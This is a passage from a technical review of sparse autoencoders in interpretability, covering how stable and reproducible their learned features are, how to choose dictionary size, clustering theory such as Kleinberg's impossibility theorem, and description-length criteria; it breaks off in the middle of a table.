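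The two compounds already reproduce both activations exactly, though, so a third latent cannot reduce the error. It helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately. The argument that a large dictionary stops splitting concepts therefore depends on the same assumption as the uniqueness theorem.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts, raising $k$ from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest.

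The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary have counterparts in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a partner in each larger dictionary. The results for Gemini varied with size and sparsity:

| Dictionary size | $k$ | Matched in a second run | Matched in every larger dictionary | Matched in every larger dictionary, after retraining with $k = 128$ |
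|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, a dictionary shared barely more of its directions with a second run, which used the same settings but different random starting values, than with the larger dictionaries. Changing the size therefore seems to add little to the disagreement that different starting values already cause.

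A similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard for a theory of indivisible parts, because a compound can count as a match for one of its own parts. The directions for "blue square" and "blue", for example, have a similarity of 0.71. Peng and colleagues also compared the inputs on which latents are active, which is stricter in this respect. If the three colours and three shapes are equally common, on-off latents for "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. At a correlation threshold of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at 4,096, which is good evidence that larger dictionaries keep much of what smaller ones find. In the simulations with known atoms, about 94% to 96% persisted even at a stricter threshold of 0.8, so real embeddings fit the theory less well than data made to satisfy it.

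Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. However, this could happen without atoms, because common patterns contribute more to the loss, and training would probably settle on them more reliably even if they could be divided further.

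A related prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts share latents for whatever the texts have in common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one with Wikipedia material and one without. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the SAE directions matched. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, and usually about 1% did. This rules out the possibility that any method would find the same directions in such similar data. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions must all be perpendicular and can rotate freely when several have nearly the same variance.

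To test the prediction about parents and children, the researchers used three hierarchies based on the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. They looked for the single latent that best detected each category. On average, detection was best at a size of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of each hierarchy, so latents for narrow categories had not replaced those for broad ones.

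As the dictionary grew, some parent latents disappeared and then returned, as predicted. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a latent for words starting with "a" activated on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent still activated on every "ah" word but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other three groups, which had their own latents. At 131,072 latents, the best one activated on at least 93% of the words in each group.

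But the larger dictionaries also had a higher $k$. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller ones with $k = 128$, the parents no longer disappeared, so the return of the parents is not clean evidence for an effect of size. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs are too sparse. But the retrained dictionaries had fewer persistent latents in five of six cases, so a high $k$ isn't better for a small dictionary in every respect.

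The tests can't show that the latents in the largest dictionary are indivisible. Peng and colleagues use them as stand-ins for atoms when they decompose the latents of smaller dictionaries. For example, one latent in the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents responds to many uses of "transform". It breaks down mainly into latents for transformation, the Transformers films and toys, change, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. These are easier to understand than the original latent, but a larger dictionary might divide them too. No dictionary with more than 32,768 latents had a second run, so it is also unclear how many of the stand-ins another run would find.

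Both are embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the activations inside language models as a natural next test. Most of the evidence on random starting values comes from such activations, and it is less favourable.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a number called the seed. If training recovered a model's true features, the seed should affect only the order of the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs from different seeds on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

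Two dictionaries for a layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared only 42% of them. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well when it would be active. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. So a single run misses some interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model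 uses.

These results don't refute the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery only of the common atoms. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, though some unshared latents were active very often. Training can also get stuck in a solution much worse than the best one, in which case the principle doesn't apply. Still, runs agreed less as dictionaries grew. A core of common latents is reproducible, but there is no sign yet of a dictionary size at which the rest become reproducible too.

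Paulo and Belrose found that separate runs agreed less when $k$ was raised, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If most SAEs are too sparse, raising $k$ should bring them closer to the true features and make separate runs agree more.

Runs can agree on the wrong dictionary. With coloured shapes and $k = 1$, every successful run with nine latents would find the nine compounds, although the model has six atoms. A higher $k$ removes the pressure to learn compounds, but it also gives training more ways to build the same activation. Recovering a unique set of features requires agreement between runs, but that agreement doesn't prove that the features are the model's own.

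### Unstable latents that share a subspace

With two runs, a researcher can only tell whether a latent has a match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, and estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. The average probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

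The unstable latents matter less to the model. Switching them off worsened reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than switching off stable ones. This was true even though the researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less than half as often on average. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

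Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable, although automatic descriptions of them could still score well. The stable latents in the trained model therefore reflect something it has learned. This is the most favourable evidence from repeated runs for the idea that there are real features to recover.

The share of stable latents depends heavily on how sparsity is enforced. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents at a similar L0, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%, in line with Paulo and Belrose's earlier results.

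When a latent from one run does not reappear in another, the new dictionary may lack that information or may have divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the dictionaries divide it differently. The unstable latents of one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable latents' subspace also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs.

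To show how this could happen, they made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so the 20 features can replace one another in countless ways.

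The atomic postulate excludes this case because any three directions in a plane have a combination that adds up to zero, which violates the inequality that keeps atoms distinct. If real models store features this way, the activations determine the subspace but not a unique list of directions within it.

It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-2. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. They are therefore much less confined than the 20 features in a plane in the artificial case, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues present the artificial case as one mechanism that can produce instability, not as an explanation of every unstable latent.

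Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. The right unit may be a latent, a subspace or a larger circuit, depending on what stays the same when conditions change. Disagreement over individual latents may therefore matter less to someone choosing a dictionary size if their task needs only the subspace.

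### Conditions for a reproducible dictionary

Instability might also come from the SAE rather than the activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when training must lead to the same result. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same latent values, apart from order and sign. This is a weaker goal than finding a model's true features, but researchers can measure it without knowing what those features are.

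A reproducible dictionary doesn't guarantee a unique set of active latents. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. This can happen with the toy dictionary of "French", "question" and "question in French" if two latents may be active at once. A French question can then be described exactly by "French" and "question" together or by "question in French" alone, so two researchers using the same directions could disagree about whether the latent "French" is active.

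Nelson and colleagues also proved that the dictionary and the latents' values are nearly identifiable if the reconstruction error is low and the latents active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular. The latents must also occur in varied enough combinations, and their strengths must vary over a region with some volume. Unlike the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, this one needs only the combinations that actually occur, but both exclude features that are only on or off.

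These conditions suggested three changes to the standard TopK design. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative values, so that one latent could represent two opposites, added a penalty for overlap between latents that are active together, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. They then measured how far two runs agreed on which latents were active, where 1 means complete agreement:

| Design | Artificial activations | Pythia-160M |
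|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 |

On artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions, the complete design was almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M it was slightly less reproducible than the original, although it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Alternatively, real activations may not be sums of a few directions from a fixed list, in which case better training wouldn't help. We can't use the theorem to decide between these explanations, because its guarantee becomes tight only as the error approaches zero, and the error on Pythia-160M was well above zero.

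### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary might not explain how a model works. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) criticizes the view that all of a model's mechanisms can be usefully broken down into atoms, each a direction with a specific function. He wrote that this view was widespread among interpretability researchers but few had stated it explicitly.

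One of Smith's objections applies to versions of the hypothesis in which every atom stands for a concept that people understand. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain what gives that feature its meaning, and adding another feature would only repeat the problem. In a later review of his essay, Smith called this objection probably fatal to such versions and said he should have been more confident about it. He thinks representations get their meaning from what the model does with them, so research should start from their function.

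This objection barely weakens the atomic postulate, which doesn't specify what atoms mean. Smith himself finds a version that leaves their interpretation open more defensible, though he is still sceptical of it. He also argued that, under a strong hypothesis, there should be a set of true features on which a wide enough or well-tuned SAE converges. In 2024 he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Later experiments found such evidence in toy models, where SAEs with suitable settings recovered all 50 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. For real models, the evidence so far shows convergence only on a shared core of features.

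His argument about tacit representation also applies to the atomic theory. A chess program can rank moves by applying an explicit rule to the position or by searching through many possible continuations. A program that searches may act on a reason for preferring a move without storing that reason anywhere as a separate quantity. If a language model works partly in this way, a dictionary could recover every atom in its activations and still have no latent for what an investigator wants to find.

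## Choosing the number of clusters, and what carries over

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) existed. Clustering sorts data points into groups of similar points, and most clustering methods need the number of groups in advance. K-means, the best-known method, places $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and adjusts the centres to minimise $W_K$, the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres. Like an SAE's reconstruction error, $W_K$ can't determine the right number by itself, because it keeps falling as $K$ grows and reaches zero when every point has its own cluster.

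### Two clusters or three

Suppose six houses stand along a road, at 0, 1, 10, 11, 50 and 51 kilometres. They form three tight pairs, but two of the pairs are much closer to each other than to the third. We could group the houses into two clusters (the first four and the last two) or into three (the pairs).

| Number of clusters $K$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares $W_K$ | 2801.5 | 101.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
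| Ratio $W_{K-1}/W_K$ | – | 27.6 | 67.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average silhouette | – | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The elbow method plots $W_K$ against $K$ and looks for the bend where the curve stops falling steeply. Here the second cluster removes 96% of the original sum of squares and the third removes less than 4%, so the bend is at two. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) instead chooses the $K$ with the highest ratio $W_{K-1}/W_K$. This gives three, because the third cluster removes almost 99% of the sum of squares that remained after the second. The elbow is therefore at two or three, depending on whether we measure each improvement against the original total or against the remainder.

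Rousseeuw (1987) introduced the silhouette, which scores each point separately. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score is close to 1 when the point is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative when it is nearer to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster scores 0. With three clusters, the house at 10 kilometres has $a = 1$ and $b = 9.5$, which gives 0.89. With two clusters, $a$ is 6.7 and $b$ is 40.5, which gives 0.84. The average over all six houses is highest with three clusters.

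So the elbow in the plot gives two clusters and the silhouette gives three, and both answers are defensible. Someone deciding how many clinics the road needs might well say two, while someone counting hamlets would say three.

The position of the far pair also affects the answer. If those two houses stood at 100 and 101 kilometres, the silhouette would be higher for two clusters (0.95) than for three (0.93), and the ratio formula would also switch to two. The first four houses would then count as one cluster instead of two, even though none of them had moved.

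Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) proposed the gap statistic, which compares the data with a reference that has no clusters, such as points scattered evenly over the same range:

$$\text{Gap}(K) = E^*[\log W_K] - \log W_K$$

The first term is the average of $\log W_K$ over many simulated reference datasets. A large gap means that $K$ clusters fit the real data much better than they fit structureless data. The researcher takes the smallest $K$ for which $\text{Gap}(K) \ge \text{Gap}(K+1) - s_{K+1}$, where $s_{K+1}$ allows for random variation in the simulations. Unlike the silhouette, this method can select $K = 1$, meaning that there is only one cluster. However, the researcher has to decide what data without clusters would look like.

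A further approach is to treat the clusters as a probability model, usually a mixture of $K$ bell curves. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) then charges for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of points and $L$ the likelihood, which is the probability density the fitted model gives to the data. A lower BIC is better. If all the bell curves have the same width, the BIC for the houses is 48.8 with two clusters and 32.6 with three. Six points are too few for this comparison to mean much, since BIC is an approximation for large samples. With six bell curves the formula fails, because each curve can shrink onto one house and make the likelihood infinite.

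BIC can also overcount groups, and more data won't fix this. It estimates how many bell curves describe the data well, and a single group with a curved or lopsided shape may need several, just as one feature manifold can occupy many latents.

### Stable at the wrong number

These methods, as von Luxburg (2010) points out in *Clustering stability*, implicitly have to define "what a clustering is" before they can compare different numbers of clusters. Stability methods try to avoid this by requiring only that similar datasets give similar clusters. For each $K$, the researcher makes several altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise, and clusters each version. The instability is the expected disagreement between two of the results:

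$$\text{Instab}(K, n) = E\left[d\big(C_K(S), C_K(S')\big)\right]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are two samples of $n$ points, and $C_K$ is the clustering that the algorithm produces from each. A common choice for $d$ is the share of points that the two clusterings label differently, after matching their labels as well as possible. The method selects the $K$ with the lowest instability.

The researcher still has to decide how much to alter the data. Too much alteration destroys the structure, while too little makes every clustering look stable. Instability also tends to rise with $K$ even when the data have no clusters, so von Luxburg recommends correcting for this, for instance by dividing by the instability on reference data without clusters. In 2010 she knew of no convincing study that compared the many versions of the method.

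Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál raised a more basic objection in 2006 by studying an ideal version of K-means that always finds the lowest possible sum of squares. With enough data, this algorithm is stable when one solution is clearly the best and unstable when several are tied. Stability therefore shows that the best solution for a given $K$ is unique, which can be true even when $K$ is wrong.

Von Luxburg illustrates this with three clusters arranged like the houses, with two close together. Suppose many houses are spread evenly over the three one-kilometre stretches, and we repeatedly draw large samples of them. With $K = 2$, ideal K-means always groups the two nearby stretches, so the result is stable. It is also stable with $K = 3$. With $K = 4$, the algorithm has to split one of the three stretches. All three are equally good to split, so its choice changes from sample to sample. With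 $K = 6$, it splits every stretch in half and is stable again. Stability rules out four and five clusters but doesn't distinguish between two, three and six.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

If each of these methods has a weakness, perhaps a better one would have none. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that this is impossible for one plausible list of requirements. He considered functions that take the distances between points and return a partition, meaning a division into clusters in which each point belongs to exactly one. The function has to determine the number of clusters itself. He proposed three properties:

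- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition. Measuring the road in miles should give the same clusters.
- **Richness.** Every possible partition is the answer for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** If points in the same cluster move closer together, or points in different clusters move further apart, the partition stays the same.

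No function has all three properties. The proof shows that a function with scale invariance and consistency cannot return both a partition and a finer version of it, even for different distances. Suppose a function returns two clusters for some distances and three for others, where the three come from splitting one of the two. Consistency implies that each of these partitions has a pair of thresholds, and the function must return that partition whenever all distances within its clusters are below one threshold and all distances between them are above the other.

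Suppose the function returns the two clusters whenever distances within them are at most 10 and distances between them are at least 30, and the three clusters whenever distances within them are at most 1 and distances between them are at least 20. We can then place three pairs of houses so that the houses in each pair are 0.1 apart, the first two pairs are 10 apart, and the third pair is 30 from both. This meets the thresholds for two clusters. Doubling every distance gives 0.2, 20 and 60, which meets the thresholds for three. Scale invariance requires the same answer both times, so the function can't exist. The argument works for any thresholds, because we can put the houses within each pair as close together as necessary. Richness requires every partition to be a possible answer, including partitions that split the clusters of another, so it can't hold together with the other two properties.

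The theorem is therefore about granularity. Without a fixed unit of distance, a consistent method cannot determine when a group is tight enough to be one cluster and when its parts are far enough apart to be several.

Kleinberg also showed that any two of the properties are compatible. His examples all use single linkage, which starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. Only the rule for stopping differs:

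| Stop when | Properties it has | Result for the houses |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ clusters remain | Scale invariance, consistency | Whatever $K$ the researcher chose |
| The next join is longer than $r$ | Richness, consistency | Three clusters for $r = 5$ km, two for $r = 20$ km |
| The next join is longer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest distance | Scale invariance, richness | Three clusters for $\alpha = 0.1$, two for $\alpha = 0.3$ |

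Each rule requires the researcher to supply a number, which determines whether the first four houses form one cluster or two.

### Replies to the theorem

Most replies object to consistency. When the third pair of houses moved from 50 to 100 kilometres away, only the distances between clusters changed. Consistency therefore requires the answer to stay at three, but it is reasonable to say the first four houses now look more like a single group. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, give a similar example in which six good clusters move apart in a way that makes three clusters the better description. They argue that the six-cluster description is as good as before, but the three-cluster description has improved more.

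They therefore put the requirements on a quality measure, which scores any clustering of any dataset. Their version of consistency requires only that such a change not lower the score of the original clustering, though it may raise the score of another clustering even more. The three requirements are compatible under this version, and Ackerman and Ben-David conclude that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism and not from clustering itself.

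However, compatible axioms do not settle the number of clusters. Ackerman and Ben-David offer several measures that satisfy their axioms, and two of them give different answers for the six houses. The first, called weakest link, is the longest step one must take to walk from house to house within a cluster, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower is better. It is 0.23 for two clusters, 0.11 for three and 1 for four or five, so three is best.

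The second measure, relative margin, uses one representative house per cluster. For each remaining house, it divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. Lower is again better. The score is 0.107 for two clusters, 0.075 for three and 0.025 for five, so five is best. That makes little sense for three pairs of houses. Five scores best because five of the six houses are then representatives, which leaves only one to be scored.

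*A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (Zadeh and Ben-David, 2012) keeps Kleinberg's consistency requirement but gives the clustering function the number of clusters, $K$, as an input. Richness then requires only that every partition into $K$ clusters be possible. One partition into $K$ clusters can't be a finer version of another partition into $K$ clusters, so Kleinberg's contradiction can't arise. Single linkage meets all the requirements, as does minimising the total distance between points in the same cluster.

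To separate these methods, Zadeh and Ben-David add a requirement that the result depend only on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the points. Only single linkage meets both this requirement and the earlier ones. Zadeh and Ben-David don't expect every user to want the added requirement. It suits data such as folk tales copied from earlier copies, where two very different versions can belong together because a chain of similar versions connects them. For other data, a different method may be right. Their result helps users choose a method for a task, but the number of clusters must be chosen another way.

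Cohen-Addad and colleagues try to supply the number of clusters as well. They require consistency only if the number given by their ratio formula stays the same. In the example with the houses, that number changes from three to two, so the clusters may change too. Single linkage satisfies this version of consistency for all data. They proved that K-means satisfies it if the clusters are similar in size and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. These results show that a method can be coherent once we accept a formula for the right number, but they don't show that the formula is right.

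Another option is to relax consistency so that the new partition may be a finer or coarser version of the old one. Kleinberg noted that some clustering functions satisfy all three properties with this change, as *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) recounts. Versions of all three can also hold together if a method returns a tree of clusters instead of a single partition, according to *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026).

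### Clusters for a purpose

Some statisticians concluded that the search for a universal criterion was a mistake. In *Clustering: Science or Art?*, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012) argued that researchers can't evaluate a clustering without knowing its intended use. A clustering that helps a biologist form hypotheses may be useless for compressing data, so a score that ignores the intended use can't establish which of two clusterings is better.

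Hennig (2015), in *What Are the True Clusters?*, argued that a dataset can contain several real groupings, and that which of them count as the true clusters depends on what the researcher means by a cluster. A researcher might define a cluster as a set of points that are all close to one another, for instance, or as a set separated from the rest by a gap. These definitions can conflict, since a long chain of points may be well separated from everything else even though its two ends are far apart.

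The number of clusters still isn't arbitrary, because the data determine it once someone has set an acceptable distance. The road needs three clinics if every house must be within 2 kilometres of one, and two if 10 kilometres is acceptable.

### What carries over to dictionaries

Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs. It concerns partitions, in which each point belongs to exactly one cluster, while an SAE's dictionary can describe a question in French with one latent for French and another for questions. His proof relies on the clustering function returning only one partition, either coarse or fine. A dictionary could have a "punctuation" latent and a "comma" latent that both activate on the same token, although absorption and splitting often prevent this.

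An SAE takes its dictionary size as an input, just as the clustering methods in Zadeh and Ben-David's setting take the number of clusters. The closest parallel is a TopK autoencoder with one active latent, which assigns each activation to a single direction and so is nearly a clustering method. Even in that case, their result would imply that the requirements are compatible because someone, rather than the method, has chosen the size.

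Every clustering criterion contains a decision about what counts as a good description, and that does carry over to decomposing a model's representations. For example, the error curve for the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, discussed earlier, has no sharp bend, but the ratio formula, applied to each doubling, still selects 1,536 latents, the second-smallest size, because the first doubling divides the error by 1.23 and the last by only 1.06. If the series had started at 3,072 latents, the formula would have selected 6,144. When the error falls smoothly, the formula's choice depends mostly on where the series begins.

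Stability would also favour small dictionaries, because separate runs agree less as the dictionary grows. But instability rises with the number of clusters requested even when the data have no clusters, so some of this decline might occur even if larger dictionaries were no worse. Comparing SAEs of each size with same-sized SAEs trained on structureless data would help to show how much of the decline comes from size alone. Gerasimov and colleagues used a reference of this kind, a GPT-2 with random weights.

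The objection of Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál also applies, because runs can agree on a wrong dictionary, such as the nine compounds for the coloured shapes. Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. K-means and SAE training can both stop at a local optimum, so two runs may differ because of their starting points even if the best solution is unique.

BIC has no simple equivalent for an ordinary SAE, which isn't a probability model and so has no likelihood. BIC's central idea, penalizing larger descriptions, is easier to apply by counting bits.

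### How researchers choose a width in 2026

Researchers who apply SAEs to a new model often choose the width with a sweep, in which they train SAEs of a few widths, compare diagnostics and keep one. They usually state the width as an expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in the data. Three sweeps from 2026 show how much the choice depends on the diagnostics.

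The sweep with the widest range is in *ELROND*, where Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) study image generators. They decompose gradients, which describe how the representation of a word such as "monster" would have to change to turn one generated image into another. For this word they trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, always with 32 active latents, and counted the latents that were active on at least one input:

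| Dictionary size | Latents in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but uses only about six times as many latents. Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the additional capacity is wasted, and they use the smallest size in all their experiments because it is the most efficient.

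That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a compact set of controls for an image generator, but the table is not evidence that the data contain about 1,500 features. The number of latents in use rose by 41% to 49% with every doubling of the dictionary size and shows no sign of levelling off. The largest dictionary also had more latents than training gradients, which could explain why so many stayed unused. And the count doesn't show whether the additional latents were new directions, finer versions of old ones or noise. For someone looking for rare variations, the same table could be a reason to use a larger dictionary.

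Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, used a different standard for models that mark tumours in brain scans. They compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 by reconstruction error, explained variance, the share of dead latents and how interpretable the latents were. The smallest dictionary had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest had split its latents further and had many more dead ones. They chose 16 as the best balance, using their own judgment to weigh the criteria because no formula combines them.

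In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same dictionary size, 1,280 latents, for five models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. Between about 2% and 24% of the latents were never used, depending on the model and the hospital database, so a size that suits one model may be too large for another trained on the same records. They also calculated a silhouette score to check whether the trained latents fell into groups, rather than to choose the dictionary size. The score was only 0.073, which they took as a sign that the dictionary is fine-grained and not a few coarse clusters.

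Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) ran the most cautious of the three sweeps in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, which studies a model that infers the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They tested expansion factors of 2, 4 and 8 and chose 4, which gives 1,024 latents for 256-dimensional activations. Their diagnostics included reconstruction quality, how well the model's predictions were preserved, overlap between decoder directions and the number of dead latents. They deliberately left out any measure of whether the latents matched known physical quantities, because they might then have selected the dictionary that best fit their expectations, making any match weaker evidence.

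They describe the chosen dictionary as a convention for reporting results, "not a claim that this basis is privileged". They trained dictionaries of the same width from four seeds, also tried other dictionary designs, and draw conclusions about the model only from patterns that recur. This protects their findings from chance features of a single run. It protects less well against a poor choice of width, because all four seeds used the same width.

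## Choosing dictionary size by description length

We can compare dictionaries of different sizes by counting bits. A telegraph company could shorten its messages with a codebook that replaces common phrases with numbers. A bigger codebook turns more phrases into single numbers, but the numbers get longer, and the company has to send a longer codebook to every office. The best codebook minimizes the combined length of the messages and the codebook.

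The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen pioneered, applies this reasoning to models of data. It recommends the model with the smallest value of

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model})$$

The length of a two-part code is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. An ideal code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event with probability $p$. The total is large if the model is too simple to describe the data compactly, or so complex that its own description is long. Using the BIC to choose the number of clusters involves a similar trade-off.

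Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, used the principle to choose how many entries a dictionary for images should have. They counted the bits needed for the dictionary, the coefficients and the remaining errors.

### The cost of one activation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this approach to SAEs. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the SAE's decoder. For each activation, the sender transmits only the active latents and their values, and the friend uses them to reconstruct the activation. The MDL-SAE is the SAE that needs the fewest bits while keeping the reconstruction error below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to send the decoder, because it is sent only once and adds fewer bits per activation as the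 dataset grows.

A simple bound shows how size enters. Picking out one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. If its value takes another $B$ bits and $L_0$ latents are active on average, the description length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the description of each active latent, so it helps only if $L_0$ falls enough to compensate. One public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 65. Each active latent takes 21.6 bits to describe, 14.6 for its index and 7 for its value. A dictionary twice as large would have to reach the same error with about three fewer active latents to shorten the description.

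Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this SAE with two extremes: sending all 768 numbers of the raw activation, and using a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, the length used in training. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ latents, and identifying one takes 1,999 bits.

| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
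| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One latent per possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for the last case. When a reader questioned this figure under the online version, an author explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, but the paper's formula adds them. With the correction, the one-latent extreme has a shorter description than the raw activation. The SAE's description is still the shortest, so an intermediate size still beats both extremes.

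The comparison also sets an SAE that explains only 93% of the variance against two extremes that are exact, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The giant dictionary's figure assumes that every sequence of 128 tokens is equally likely, but real text is much more predictable. The giant dictionary would beat the SAE's 1,405 bits with any code for text that needed fewer than 11 bits per token, and a code based on GPT-2 Small's predictions would need roughly five. A better code would shorten the SAE's description too, but it would no longer be obvious that the SAE's was the shortest. The main objection to the giant dictionary is that it has about $10^{602}$ directions, and the formula leaves out the bits needed to send them.

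### When a latent for "both" pays for itself

A penalty on the number of active latents always favours a compound latent for two on-off concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that counting bits can give a different answer. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have two latents, A and B, or three: "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. If the sender codes each latent separately, a latent that is active with probability $p$ costs, on average,

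$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. The totals depend on how often the concepts occur together:

| | $L_0$ with two latents | $L_0$ with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
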